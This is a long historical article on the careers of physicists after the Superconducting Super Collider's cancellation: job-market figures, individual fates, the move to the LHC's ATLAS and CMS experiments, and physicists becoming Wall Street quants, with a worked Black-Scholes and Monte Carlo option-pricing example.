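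American universities now produce more physicists than at either earlier peak. They awarded a record 2,067 physics PhDs in 2024–25, according to *Roster of Physics Departments with Enrollment and Degree Data, 2025* (Mulvey, 2026), although first-year enrolment fell by 7% the following autumn. The share of graduates taking postdocs fell from 67% in 2004 to 45% for the class of 2016, according to *Physics Doctorates* (Mulvey and Pold, 2019). In the classes of 2021 and 2022, about 50% took postdocs and 43% took potentially permanent jobs, mostly in the private sector (APS, 2024). Among the 2016 to 2020 graduates in potentially permanent jobs, only 19% worked in physics itself, while 30% worked in computing or data science. Nearly one in five physics PhDs who entered the workforce in 2024 develop AI, according to APS News' *AIP report* (2025).

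### How much the cancellation added

Between 1992 and 1997, new physics PhDs outnumbered openings by roughly 350 to 500 a year, or more than 2,500 over the six years. Even if all 190 of the SSC Laboratory's physicists had left the field, they would have made up less than 8% of that total. If an equal number of users funded by the project had also left, as Jim Dunlea did, the share would have been only about 15%.

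The SSC also stopped hiring physicists. Its laboratory was not among the 28 national laboratories whose openings Kirby and Czujko counted, so the loss of its jobs was not part of the shortage they found. If it had hired its physicists evenly over four years, it would have added about 50 openings a year to the 800, closing about a seventh of the gap.

These estimates cover physics as a whole, and the published job figures do not separate out high-energy physics. The effect there must have been much larger, because the SSC was to have been the centre of that field for decades. Jeff Bowers entered MIT a month before the cancellation, hoping to work on the collider. He wrote in MIT Technology Review's *Keeping the Science Gears Turning* that professors advised him to switch to branches of physics with jobs in industry or defence. He added a degree in computer engineering as insurance, found that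 it bored him, and in 1997 decided to become a particle physicist anyway.

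## Where did the laboratory's physicists go?

In October 1994, the journal Science estimated that about half of the SSC Laboratory's physicists had found work outside their field. Physics Today repeated the estimate in August 1995 without explaining how Science had arrived at it, how many physicists it covered or what counted as outside the field.

Newsweek printed more detailed figures five weeks after Science, also without citing a source. *No Ph.D.s Need Apply* reported that 28% of the physicists who lost their jobs were still unemployed, and that 55% of those who had found jobs were in high-energy physics. Others had gone to pension funds, banks and brokerage houses. If these percentages describe the laboratory's 190 physicists with doctorates, the numbers are as follows.

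| Situation in December 1994 | Share | Number of physicists |
|---|---|---|
| Working in high-energy physics | 40% | 75 |
| Working elsewhere | 32% | 62 |
| Unemployed | 28% | 53 |

The two estimates are consistent if Science counted only the physicists who already had new jobs. By Newsweek's figures, 45% of those physicists worked outside high-energy physics, which is close to half. If Science meant half of all 190 physicists, then 95 would have been outside the field in October, but Newsweek's figures allow for at most 62 in December. The two magazines may have used the same survey, in which case Newsweek's figures help explain Science's estimate but don't confirm it.

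The final share who left high-energy physics depends on what the 53 unemployed physicists did next. It would be 32% if all of them returned to the field, 60% if none did, and 45% if they divided in the same way as the colleagues who found work sooner. Physicists who had already searched for months without success were probably less likely to return, so the true share is more likely to be above 45% than below it.

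Some who left high-energy physics will have stayed in physics. A detector physicist who moved to a hospital to work on radiation treatment would count as "elsewhere" in the table, though the work might still be physics research. The share who left physics research altogether was therefore probably lower. Physics Today wrote only that "many" had done so.

In 1989, 43% of all employed physics PhDs in the United States already worked outside physics, so it is less unusual than it sounds that half of the laboratory's physicists left the field. But the 43% had built up over whole careers, while the laboratory's physicists who left did so within about a year.

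Unemployment among the laboratory's physicists was more than eleven times the 2.4% rate that Newsweek reported for all physicists in 1993. Those laid off between January and March 1994 had been searching for at least eight months. Most of them had probably used up their severance, which was worth about five months' pay to the average employee and fewer months' pay to a physicist on an above-average salary.

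Newsweek's percentages may not describe the 190 exactly. They cover physicists "thrown out of work" by the cancellation, a group that could include research associates at universities and exclude physicists who were still on the laboratory's payroll that December, helping to close it.

### Fermilab's eighteen places

John Peoples, who was running Fermilab while closing the SSC Laboratory, said he would hire 18 of the SSC's 150 high-energy physicists for Fermilab, Physics Today reported in February 1994. He had some room because 120 people were about to retire from Fermilab or leave for other reasons, though presumably not all were physicists.

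Peoples knew the Texas staff and ran the American laboratory whose work was closest to theirs, but he had places for only 12% of them. If he hired all 18, they made up about a quarter of the 75 physicists who, by Newsweek's figures, had found new jobs in high-energy physics by the end of 1994. The Dallas Observer's 2012 feature *How Texas Came Within an Atom’s Breadth of Discovering the God Particle* says that others went to universities, to Stanford's accelerator laboratory and to CERN. There were too few openings, so some of them must have taken posts that would otherwise have gone to younger physicists who had never worked in Texas.

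### What happened to particular people

Journalists described what happened to a handful of physicists. Five of the people below worked at the laboratory, fewer than 3% of its physicists. The others were at universities and had expected to use the collider, or had hoped that it would create jobs.

| Kind of physicist | Person | Link to the SSC | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | Fred Gilman | Laboratory's deputy director | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University |
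| Theorist | Malcolm Duncan | None formal; taught at the University of Iowa | Lawyer in Chicago |
| Theorists | Two Harvard PhD students | None formal | Investment bank in New York |
| Detector physicist | George Yost | Laboratory employee | Still looking in mid-1995 |
| Detector physicist | Jim Dunlea | User, paid through the University of Rochester | Consultant working at Fidelity Investments |
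| Experimental physicist | Cas Milner | Laboratory employee | Wall Street, later independent consulting |
| Accelerator physicist | John McGill | Laboratory employee | Still closing down its computers in mid-1995 |
| Student planning to work on magnets | Seamus Blackley | Arranging a postdoc at the laboratory | Video games |
| Physicist in management | Raphael Kasper | Laboratory's associate director | Research administrator at Columbia University |

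The two senior managers did well. Gilman had joined in 1989 to build up the physics research division. He was the last person Universities Research Association still employed as a physicist at the SSC, and in July 1995 he took a named chair at Carnegie Mellon, where he was still a professor in 2012. Kasper became associate vice provost for research at Columbia, according to Edge's short biographical note *Raphael Kasper*, which gives no dates. People at their level had reputations and contacts that did not depend on the SSC.

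McGill and Yost kept their salaries into 1995 by doing work outside physics. McGill ran the computing department, where he mainly collected the machines and shut them down. Yost, the former GEM leader, helped manage the library. McGill thought that many colleagues had overreacted when they first saw "nothing but darkness and death for the field", and he still saw a few openings in accelerator research. Yost hoped for a permanent job in physics but expected to live on contract programming, if he could get any. Physics Today interviewed both men before either had found a new post.

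Milner had worked on the SSC for four years. When he sold his house in Dallas, he lost all his equity, and he told the Dallas Observer that he had to bring a cheque to the closing because the sale did not cover the mortgage. The newspaper did not explain the loss, but hundreds of his colleagues were leaving the area at about the same time. The Energy Department's $15,000 allowance for each employee had to cover losses like this as well as moving costs. University posts were slow to appear, and Milner went to Wall Street.

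Milner later returned to technical work. *Issues that pushed the SSC's demise* (Milner, 2017), a letter to Physics Today sent from Dallas, mentions that he helped plan the clean-up of the Fukushima nuclear plant. *Cas Milner*, a profile on the website of Capital Factory, a Texas organisation for start-ups, describes experimental particle physics as his "first career" and lists artificial intelligence and simulation among his current fields. A 1995 survey of the staff would have recorded him as a physicist lost to finance, which was true but covered only part of his working life.

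### People who left without having worked there

The laboratory did not employ Dunlea, Duncan or Blackley, who are often used as examples of physicists driven out of the field by the SSC's cancellation. The cancellation also mattered more to some of them than to others.

Dunlea had the closest link to the SSC, since SSC money paid his salary. He began work at Fidelity, an investment company in Boston, in February 1994, less than four months after the vote. Physics Today presented him as an example of the move from physics to finance, but his employer was I-Kinetics, a consulting firm that helped companies adopt new information systems, so he could equally well count as someone who went into computing.

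Duncan would probably have left physics anyway. Associated Press' *Disgruntled PhDs Find Themselves in School of Hard Knocks* (1997) lists five temporary jobs in the 12 years after his Oxford doctorate, in Michigan, Pennsylvania, Switzerland, Minnesota and Iowa. During his first year at Iowa, before Congress cancelled the SSC, he realised that the post could not lead to tenure because the university was not giving theorists permanent places (Houghteling, 2001, *Malcolm Duncan and the New Laws of Physics*). He had done some of the early calculations for the collider and hoped that it would revive the job market. After the cancellation he had no reason to keep waiting, and he resigned in 1994. He trained as a lawyer at the University of Minnesota and in 1998 joined a Chicago firm that handles intellectual property for technology companies.

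Blackley's decision followed directly from the vote. He was a graduate student at Tufts University, arranging a postdoc on the SSC's magnets, when he saw the news on television. He abandoned his half-written thesis and looked for work, he told Feder (2015) in *From supercolliders to robot lungs*. The two Harvard students were the roommates of Blyth (2013), who recalled that they saw the academic market "collapsing around them" and joined an investment bank. Their enthusiasm for the mathematics helped draw Blyth to Wall Street too, so the cancellation indirectly influenced at least one person with no connection to particle physics.

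### Explaining what a physicist can do

Dunlea told Physics Today that one of his problems "was getting people to understand what you did and what skills you had". His CV would say he was a research associate on GEM, and a manager at an ordinary company could not know that this could involve electronics, programming and data analysis. He got past the problem by luck, because the president of I-Kinetics had been a physicist.

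Other people found work, or at least some interest, when they had a specific skill that employers recognised. Some potential employers called McGill because he had learned about client-server systems, in which desktop computers draw on a central machine, while looking after the laboratory's computers during the shutdown. Companies could recognise that skill more easily than years of accelerator physics. Yost was teaching himself Visual BASIC, a Microsoft tool for writing Windows programs, probably for the same reason. Companies advertised for that skill, although it was much smaller than helping to lead a detector project.

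The laboratory's other staff had less to explain to employers. The Battalion reported that Dave Lambert, a computer scientist, started a job at Schlumberger the week before the first layoffs. He had worked there for four years before joining the SSC in 1990, so people there already knew what he could do. Most of the physicists had no former company to return to.

Duncan did not try industry. He assumed that companies would see no value in his skills, since "there isn't much banging of quarks" there. He may have been right about theoretical physics, but people who don't apply for this reason never find out whether employers would value them. The outplacement centre could not have helped him test his assumption, because it served only the laboratory's employees.

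### What nobody recorded

There seems to have been no later count of the 190 physicists. The estimates date from late 1994, about a year after the vote, when many people had only just started new jobs and others had none. They don't show how many of the 75 people in high-energy physics held temporary posts, or how many later left the field. Some probably did. In 2003 a particle physicist told *Science* that established researchers were moving to other subjects and that graduate students were "staying away in droves", according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about the safety of the LHC.

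Nobody published salaries either. The Wall Street jobs probably paid more than the SSC had, and Yost's contract work might have paid much less. The best account of how the cancellation affected people personally is "The Human Cost of the SSC", a 2003 letter to Science by Spencer Klein, a member of the SSC community. Klein wrote that people and their families "suffered both financially and emotionally" because they lost their jobs suddenly and then found that universities were hiring fewer particle physicists. Klein was writing from memory ten years later, and gave no numbers in the passage that the law article quotes.

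Historians have interviewed few of the people affected. *The Superconducting Super Collider* (Thomas, 2025) lists the interviews about the project held by the American Institute of Physics, most of which were background research for *Tunnel Visions*, a 2015 history of the SSC by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb. The 20 people interviewed include a senator, an energy secretary and two presidents' science officials. Only five had worked at the laboratory in Texas, all as managers. That selection suits a book about why the project failed. The list includes Gilman, who talked in 2020 about closing the laboratory and his work afterwards, but nobody who received a layoff notice in the winter of 1993–94 and had to find a job without a senior title.

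The published stories also depend on when journalists wrote them. In 1994 Newsweek was writing about scientists who could not find work, so it had good reason to choose bleak figures. Anniversary articles tend to feature people whose careers turned out well. Feder interviewed Blackley because he had gone on to help create Microsoft's Xbox games console, and by his account chance played a large part in the years in between. He first planned to design aerobatic aircraft, but the company never raised the money it needed, and he found his first games job through an advertisement on a noticeboard at Harvard. Blackley said many of his friends belonged to a "lost generation" who "all went and did other stuff", but nobody has interviewed them about it.

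Duncan's own verdict on leaving physics changed. As a law student in 1997, he told the Associated Press that he had devoted his life to physics but had to "get on with" his life. By 2001 he had a secure post at the Chicago firm, and he told Houghteling that law was "much more enjoyable" than the uncertain life of a scientist. The National Science Foundation already counted people like him as successes in 1997, arguing that scientific training is useful to the country wherever people apply it. Almost every physicist who left the SSC and found skilled work was a success by that standard, but far fewer were by the standard of the people who had wanted to find the Higgs boson.

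A historian with the laboratory's staff list could still answer part of the question by searching journals for the physicists' names. The search would show who was still doing research in 1996 or 2005, and in which branch of physics, but much less about the people who stopped publishing.

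## How did other physicists stay in physics?

After the SSC was cancelled in October 1993, most of its users still had jobs but no collider to work on. Over the next few years, many moved in groups to other experiments, taking their designs and equipment with them. This is redeployment, in which the employer and most of the team stay the same but the project changes. The SSC Laboratory's own physicists lost their employer, so they could not be redeployed, and roughly half left the field.

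The obvious replacement was the LHC, which was still only a proposal. CERN wanted to build it in an existing 27-kilometre tunnel and collide protons at a total energy of 14 TeV, about a third of the SSC's 40 TeV. Harvard's physicists were not enthusiastic. In *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives*, a Harvard Crimson article from February 1994, Hsu reported that Gary Feldman called the LHC "a much larger gamble" and that the Nobel laureate Sheldon Glashow said it might be "the only game in town".

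The lower energy mattered because a proton's energy is shared among the quarks and gluons inside it, and usually only one of these from each proton collides hard. Riordan (2016), a historian of the SSC, puts the energy available for making new particles at about a tenth of the total. With less energetic protons, the most interesting collisions are rarer, and CERN planned to compensate by producing far more collisions. Bunches of protons would cross 40 million times a second, with about 20 collisions per crossing (CERN, 1997), while the SSC's designers had aimed for about one. LHC detectors would therefore have to survive more radiation and pick out rare events from many more overlapping collisions. American groups had already spent years on both problems for the SSC, so they had relevant experience to offer.

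### The Drell panel

Days after the vote, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary asked her department's High Energy Physics Advisory Panel for a new long-term plan. The advisory panel gave the job to a smaller panel led by Sidney Drell, deputy director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC). Its members included six particle physicists in their thirties, a research director from CERN and a condensed matter physicist who had worried about the SSC's cost, according to Physics Today's *HEPAP Calls for Joining CERN's LHC and for $150 Million Program 'Bump'*. Drell's panel received more than 400 letters and e-mails, held meetings around the country, and reported in May 1994.

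The panel's main recommendation was to join the LHC. It suggested spending about $400 million by 2003, much of it in the United States on magnets and detector parts, though it admitted in a footnote that there was "nothing magic" about the figure (AIP's *Vision for the Future of High-Energy Physics*, 1994). Drell called this a "lean" level of involvement.

The panel also wanted an extra $50 million a year for three years, on top of an annual budget of about $650 million. The rest of the field had been losing buying power while the SSC was under construction. AIP's *Funding Scenarios* (1994) reported that the department's operating and equipment budgets for high-energy physics would buy about 20% less in 1995 than in 1990, and they also had to support 15 new university groups. If Congress refused the extra money, the panel preferred closing a laboratory to making small cuts at every laboratory,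 and it still wanted the country to join the LHC (AIP's *HEPAP Subpanel Report on Vision for the Future of High Energy Physics*, 1994).

The panel consisted mostly of particle physicists, so it was likely to ask for more particle physics. Two of its members, John Huth of Harvard and Kevin Einsweiler of Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, belonged to groups that soon joined an LHC experiment. But the proposal was modest, and even Congressman Boehlert welcomed it. He told physicists they would have to lobby for it.

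The panel thought the field could recover, but it was much more pessimistic about young physicists and called the prospects for permanent jobs "bleak". About 2,500 physicists and 1,100 graduate students and postdocs worked in American high-energy physics. Joining the LHC would give established groups something to build, but the plan included no new permanent posts.

### The price of joining

On 8 December 1997, more than four years after the cancellation, American and European officials signed an agreement in which the United States promised $531 million. The published breakdowns by purpose and by agency both add up to that total.

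| Purpose | Department of Energy | National Science Foundation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| Detectors | $250 million | $81 million | $331 million |
| Total | $450 million | $81 million | $531 million |

That was less than the $640 million Congress had set aside in 1993 for closing the SSC. AIP's *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement* (1997) reported that the amount was a cap, that the United States would pay in goods and services, and that the collider and its detectors would cost $6 billion in total. The American share was therefore about 9%. Three American national laboratories would spend $110 million of the accelerator money on equipment for the places where the beams cross, and American companies would receive the other $90 million. Much of the American contribution therefore paid for work in the United States, some of it for the accelerator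 specialists, who had the fewest other employers.

Riordan writes that financial pressure forced CERN to find money and equipment outside its member states before its governing council would give the LHC final approval in 1996. Drell had told Congress in 1994, "CERN wants us, they need us." James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, still objected to the first version of the U.S. agreement with CERN, and officials had to change the terms. Jackson (1998), in *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement*, added that Congress would still have to vote on the money every year, as it had with the SSC.

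By the time of the signing, more than 550 American scientists from nearly 60 universities and six national laboratories were working on LHC detectors. CERN expected about a quarter of American experimental particle physicists to do research there.

### From SDC and GEM to ATLAS and CMS

The LHC has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and American groups began joining them well before the government had agreed to pay. Groups interested in CMS met at Fermilab on 6 and 7 April 1994, less than six months after the vote and eight months before CERN's council first approved the LHC. They chose leaders and prepared a proposal for the Department of Energy.

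George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, had warned in February that there was "limited space to join up" because the Europeans were already deciding who would build what. He may have been too pessimistic about CMS. According to US CMS, the collaboration offered the Americans full responsibility for two major parts of the detector, the muon detectors at the ends and the calorimeter for particles such as protons. The American leaders of both groups came from Fermilab.

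*Murdock (Gil) Gilchriese* (Zierler, 2021), an American Institute of Physics interview with SDC's former project manager at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, is the best account of a team changing experiments. When Congress cancelled the SSC, the leader of the Berkeley group retired, and Gilchriese took over finding everyone a place on a new experiment. The move to ATLAS took more than a year. Some of the group had been postdocs at CERN and already knew the head of ATLAS, which helped.

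The group chose work similar to what it had done for SDC, concentrating on silicon detectors, thin chips close to the collision point that record where charged particles pass. Gilchriese remembers the American designs as more advanced than the European ones because the SSC had put more money into them, and he says this caused some friction. He is not a neutral judge, but the broad claim is plausible because both machines faced the same problems of radiation and speed.

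He found the change in working culture harder. SDC had detailed cost estimates and had gone through formal government reviews, while the LHC collaborations looked to many Americans like a loose group of countries with no real budget. It took him years to see the strength of the European arrangement, in which each country felt responsible to the others. He now considers it better than the American one.

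Members of GEM also moved to other projects. *GEM R&D and Test Beam Plan* (Newman, Uijterwaal and Word, 1993), a plan for testing GEM's equipment at Fermilab, is dated one week after the SSC ended and lists William Willis of Columbia University and Barry Barish of Caltech as its two contacts. In 1996 the National Science Foundation (1996) gave Willis $274,000 so that ATLAS could develop prototypes for its calorimeter and other parts. Barish changed subjects in 1994, when he took over LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. He shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2017.

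Ryszard Stroynowski gave up a research post at Caltech in 1991 to lead the particle physics group at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, because the SSC was going to be nearby. He spent about $25 million over three years designing a giant detector magnet. His university post did not depend on the SSC. After the vote to cancel it, he felt that he could not abandon the researchers and students he had recruited, the Dallas Observer reported. His group joined ATLAS, where it built high-speed data links, and he managed the design and construction of the liquid argon calorimeter, which records the charge that particles release in very cold argon.

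Some groups planned to work on American experiments as well as the LHC. In *Research in Experimental Elementary Particle Physics*, White, De and colleagues asked the Department of Energy to support their group at the University of Texas at Arlington on three experiments from 1996 to 1998. They wanted to upgrade D0, a detector at Fermilab, and analyse its data. They also wanted to build prototypes for the LHC's ATLAS detector and develop equipment for a smaller experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. D0 could give them results while they waited for the LHC.

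### The Boston Muon Consortium

Physicists at Harvard, Tufts and Brandeis had formed the Boston Muon Consortium to work on SDC's muon detectors. They met every week at Harvard for three or four years and set up an assembly line at Tufts. W. Anthony Mann, a Tufts physicist who worked full-time on the SSC, told Hsu that the line was within two and a half weeks of mass production when the project stopped.

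Mann planned to keep the line running at a low level to prove that the design worked, which would at least have preserved what the team had learned. The consortium then found a new customer. James Bensinger, a Brandeis physicist, recalled that after the Texas collider failed "the obvious thing was to look to Europe" (*Brandeis at 75*). His CV, published by Brandeis, lists him on SDC from 1989 to 1993 and on ATLAS from 1994.

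The consortium also grew to include MIT and Boston University. It made drift tubes for ATLAS. These are gas-filled metal tubes with a fine wire along the middle. A muon passing through knocks electrons off the gas atoms, and the electrons drift to the wire. Physicists use the time this takes to work out how far from the wire the muon passed. Several layers of tubes trace the muon's path, and the more a magnet bends that path, the lower the muon's momentum.

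The University of Washington credits its own physicists with the techniques and specifications that the consortium and several other institutions used to make these tubes. The consortium therefore probably didn't build the SSC design, but it kept its people, its working relationships and its experience of making precise parts in large numbers. In 2008, more than fourteen years after work stopped at Tufts, engineers lowered the last large piece of ATLAS into place. The consortium helped build that piece's 64 precision muon chambers, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Last Large Piece of ATLAS Detector Lowered Underground*.

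The Harvard professors benefited from the change. Melissa Franklin had been developing a diamond detector that could withstand the radiation inside the SSC, and Huth sat on the Drell panel. Harvard University's *Harvard ATLAS Group* names both as leaders of the group that helped build and later upgrade the muon system at the ends of ATLAS. The two engineers Harvard had laid off were gone long before ATLAS needed people to build chambers.

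Mann himself did not want to go to CERN. He disliked the prospect of constant travel to Europe, and planned to study whether protons and neutrons decay, as well as neutrinos, very light particles that hardly interact with anything. He accepted that these subjects had less potential for a breakthrough, but he turned out to be wrong. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande experiment in Japan found that neutrinos change from one type to another in flight, which requires them to have mass. The Standard Model had treated them as massless.

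### Who could afford to wait

When the Drell panel reported, physicists expected the LHC to start around 2003. By the 1997 agreement, the expected date had moved to 2005. The first main period of data-taking ran from 2010 to 2012 (DiPetrillo 2018, *Searching for long-lived particles with displaced vertices in ATLAS at the LHC*). A physicist who finished a PhD at 28 in the year of the cancellation would have been 45 when data-taking began.

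Tenured professors could accept the long wait for the LHC because their universities paid their salaries, and designing and building a detector was a respectable way to spend a decade. But a postdoc had two or three years to produce results that would win the next job, and the LHC had no collisions to study. Most Harvard graduate students had avoided the SSC because it was so long-term, Hsu reported, and the LHC had the same drawback.

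Gilchriese found it hard to recruit postdocs to ATLAS for this reason, so he had them build equipment for ATLAS and analyse data from CDF, a detector already running at Fermilab. This gave them the full range of experience that employers expected, but it depended on a working American accelerator.

The older laboratories therefore mattered more in the 1990s, and some of the physicists who left Texas went to Fermilab and SLAC. In April 1994, Fermilab's CDF team announced evidence for the top quark, the only one of the Standard Model's six quarks not yet found. Fermilab was also building a new ring, the Main Injector, to improve its collider. SLAC was building the B factory, which would produce large numbers of particles called B mesons to study how matter differs from antimatter. But the two laboratories were competing for the same tight budget, and the Drell panel warned that their construction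 projects would strain it until 1998.

Senior physicists had also taken less risk. Riordan writes that after 1988 many of the SSC's original designers returned to tenured posts instead of moving to Texas. One was Maury Tigner, who had led the design group and went back to Cornell. Many younger physicists without tenure did move. Gilchriese was an exception among the established physicists. He joined the design group on leave from Cornell and later resigned his post there to run the laboratory's research division. The job was a poor fit, and he was briefly unemployed before Berkeley hired him in 1990.

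The University of Rochester is an example of how the two groups fared. Jim Dunlea, its research associate on GEM, had left physics by February 1994, before the university joined the LHC. By January 1998, a Rochester technician was inspecting parts at Fermilab for CMS, one of the LHC experiments.

### American high-energy physics since then

American participation in the LHC grew well beyond the level planned in the 1997 agreement. In 2008 about 420 of the almost 2,100 people in ATLAS were American physicists, engineers and graduate students (Penn Today's *World's Largest Particle Detector Nearing Completion*). By 2015 more than 1,700 scientists from American institutions were working on the LHC experiments (Kane County Connects' *U.S.-CERN Relationship Upgrade Good News for Fermilab*, 2015), about three times the number in 1997. The 1997 and 2015 counts may not include the same kinds of staff,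 but that can't explain all of such a large increase.

Particle physics research in the United States shrank. SLAC's B factory closed in 2008 and Fermilab's main collider in 2011. In 2014 P5, the panel that sets priorities for American particle physics, reported that inflation-adjusted federal funding for the field had kept falling. The decline probably hurt accelerator physicists most, since the country had fewer machines for them to run. *The Supercollider That Never Was* (Scientific American, 2013) reports that the American Physical Society's division for particle beam specialists lost 361 members between 1993 and 2013, and that its share of the society's membership fell from 3.4% to 2.3%.

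Fermilab turned to neutrinos, as Mann had. When the United States and CERN renewed their agreement in 2015, CERN was refurbishing ICARUS, a 760-ton neutrino detector, to send to Fermilab, so some equipment was now going from Europe to the United States. Nikhef's *Americans and CERN to work more closely together* describes a later statement of intent that covers American work on CERN projects and European work on American ones. It mentions a possible successor to the LHC, the Future Circular Collider, which would also be at CERN.

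## Did the cancellation send physicists to Wall Street?

Some of the SSC's physicists went to Wall Street. This is the best-known story about them, and journalists were already telling it in early 1994. But by then banks had been hiring physicists for more than ten years, for reasons unrelated to the SSC.

### Why banks wanted physicists

Most physicists in banks worked on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share, a currency or a collection of mortgages. An option is a derivative that gives its buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a certain date. An airline might buy options on fuel to protect itself against a price rise. The seller has to work out what to charge and how to avoid losing money afterwards.

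Banks began to need help with such problems in the 1970s. In *Bringing a Scientific Perspective to Wall Street*, Caravanos (2005) interviewed Emanuel Derman, a particle theorist who joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 1985. Derman said that investors had thought of bonds as safe until interest rates rose to around 15% in the years after the 1973 oil crisis. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, so banks suddenly had large risks to manage in portfolios too big to value on paper. They hired physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists for their mathematical and programming skills. Nobody had a degree in this kind of work, and there were almost no textbooks on it.

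Derman's first job was to write a program that priced options on bonds. According to CorpWatch's 2009 article *They Tried to Outsmart Wall Street*, the screen froze when he first tried to show it off, but his boss was fascinated by its graphical interface, which was a novelty on Wall Street.

These people became known as quants, short for quantitative analysts. In *Physicists in Finance* (January 1997), Pimbley, then a physicist in the New York financial industry, wrote that a quant turns the written terms of a contract into equations, solves them, and explains the answer to traders. Most financiers did not know calculus, and Pimbley thought a physicist who knew nothing about finance could be useful within six months. Banks in London also had "a strong preference for physicists over mathematicians", according to a report on the City summarised in Physics World's *Rocket science*. One bank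 complained that mathematicians had plenty of answers and went looking for problems to fit them.

### Pricing an option

In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out how to value an option by finding a way to cancel its risk. If an option gains 60 cents when the share gains a dollar, a trader who owns the option can borrow and sell 0.6 of a share, so that gains on one offset losses on the other. The 0.6 changes with the share price, so the trader has to keep adjusting the number of shares. If the trader does this constantly, the position carries no risk and should earn the ordinary interest rate. If it earned more, other traders would copy it until the extra profit disappeared.

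Applied to a very short period, this argument gives the Black-Scholes equation:

∂V/∂t + ½σ²S² ∂²V/∂S² = r(V − S ∂V/∂S)

V is the value of the option, S the share price, t the time and r the interest rate. The volatility, σ, measures how much the share's return varies. With a volatility of 20%, the return falls within about 20 percentage points of its average in two years out of three. The term ∂V/∂S is the 0.6 in the example. The left side is what the trader's position gains as time passes and the price moves, and the right side is the interest on the money tied up in it.

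The equation does not contain the share's expected growth, so an optimist and a pessimist who agree on the share's volatility should agree on the price of the option. "You don't care if it goes up or down," Derman told CorpWatch.

A physicist would notice that this is nearly the equation for heat spreading along a metal rod. Three changes of variable make it exactly that:

1. Count time backwards from the date the option expires, T, so that τ = T − t.
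2. Replace V with W = V e^(rτ), which is the option's value with interest added up to the expiry date.
3. Replace S with y = ln S + (r − ½σ²)τ. The logarithm turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, and the second term removes the steady drift in the price.

With these changes, S ∂V/∂S becomes e^(−rτ) ∂W/∂y, and S² ∂²V/∂S² becomes e^(−rτ) (∂²W/∂y² − ∂W/∂y). The time term ∂V/∂t becomes e^(−rτ) (rW − ∂W/∂τ − (r − ½σ²) ∂W/∂y). Put these into the Black-Scholes equation, and everything cancels except:

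∂W/∂τ = ½σ² ∂²W/∂y²

This is the heat equation. W corresponds to temperature, y to position along the rod, and ½σ² to how quickly the rod conducts heat. The option's value on its last day gives the starting temperatures. On that day, an option to buy at $100 is worth nothing if the share is below $100, and the difference if it is above, so the rod starts cold on one side and gets steadily hotter with distance along the other. As we move back in time from the expiry date, the heat spreads and the sharp corner in the middle becomes a smooth curve.

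Physicists have known how to solve the heat equation since the nineteenth century. The temperature at any point is an average of the starting temperatures, weighted by a bell curve that widens with time. For an option to buy at a price K, the average works out as:

V = S N(d₁) − K e^(−rT) N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + ½σ²)T] / (σ√T), d₂ = d₁ − σ√T, and N(d) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below d.

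Take a share that costs $100 today, and an option to buy it for $100 in a year. The interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 20%. d₁ is 0.07 / 0.2 = 0.35, and d₂ is 0.15. N(d₁) is 0.6368 and N(d₂) is 0.5596. The first term is $63.68 and the second is $53.23, so the option is worth $10.45.

The bank can also use the two terms to protect itself. After selling the option, it buys 0.637 of a share for $63.68, using the $10.45 from the customer and $53.23 of borrowed money, and then adjusts its holding as the share price moves. In *Computing Value*, Derman (2006) compared the option to a molecule that a bank can make out of simpler atoms.

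### The same price from a simulation

Detector physicists would have found the price another way, using the Monte Carlo method. They use it, for example, to estimate how much of a particle's energy will leak out of the back of a calorimeter. What happens to each particle is partly random, so no simple formula gives the answer. Instead, they write a program that follows one particle through the material, using random numbers to decide what happens at each step, then run it for a great many particles and take the average.

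To price the option, the calculation follows the share instead of the particle. The share's price after a year is 100 × e^(0.03 + 0.2Z), where Z is a random number from the standard bell curve. The 0.03 is the 5% interest rate minus half of σ². The formula uses the interest rate instead of the share's actual growth rate because the hedge makes the actual rate irrelevant.

A computer would draw millions of values of Z, but ten are enough to show how the method works. We can divide the bell curve into ten equally likely bands and use the middle value of each.

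| Share price after one year | Option pays |
|---|---|
| $74.16, $83.75, $90.04 or $95.40 | $0 |
| $100.49 | $0.49 |
| $105.67 | $5.67 |
| $111.30 | $11.30 |
| $117.93 | $17.93 |
| $126.78 | $26.78 |
| $143.19 | $43.19 |

The ten payments average $10.54, due in a year. At 5% interest, that is worth $10.02 today, about 4% less than the exact price of $10.45. The estimate is low because ten values leave out the rare years in which the share does extremely well. With random draws, the typical error is about $14.70 divided by the square root of the number of draws, which is 15 cents for 10,000 draws and 1.5 cents for a million.

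An option this simple doesn't need a simulation. Banks use simulations for contracts without a neat formula, such as one that depends on several prices at once. In Physics World's *City risk pays off for physicists* (1998), Jessica James, who had a doctorate in theoretical atomic physics and worked for the First National Bank of Chicago in London, described clients with money in a dozen currencies. She could show them the range of values their investments might have in future. She said Monte Carlo simulations "are things that physicists do".

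### The "SSC generation"

The story that the cancellation sent many physicists to banks owes much to *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Blyth, 2013). Stephen Blyth, who teaches a course on quantitative finance at Harvard, uses "SSC generation" to mean people with PhDs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics who moved from universities to finance in the early 1990s. He credits them with building the models that let banks trade complicated derivatives, and with creating the career of quant.

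Blyth's main evidence is the story of his two Harvard roommates, theorists who joined an investment bank after the vote. In *Physics versus finance*, published in the magazine Risk, he identified the bank as Goldman Sachs and wrote that one of the roommates still worked there.

On 11 April 1994, TIME reported that engineers who had lost their jobs at the SSC were among the "techies" heading for Wall Street. That month Derrick Bass, an undergraduate who helped run the Society of Physics Students, told The Harvard Crimson that he thought jobs were the main reason physicists chose business careers, and that the loss of the SSC "really decimates one branch of physics". Mann, the Tufts muon physicist, told Hsu in February 1994 that "the training carries over amazingly readily".

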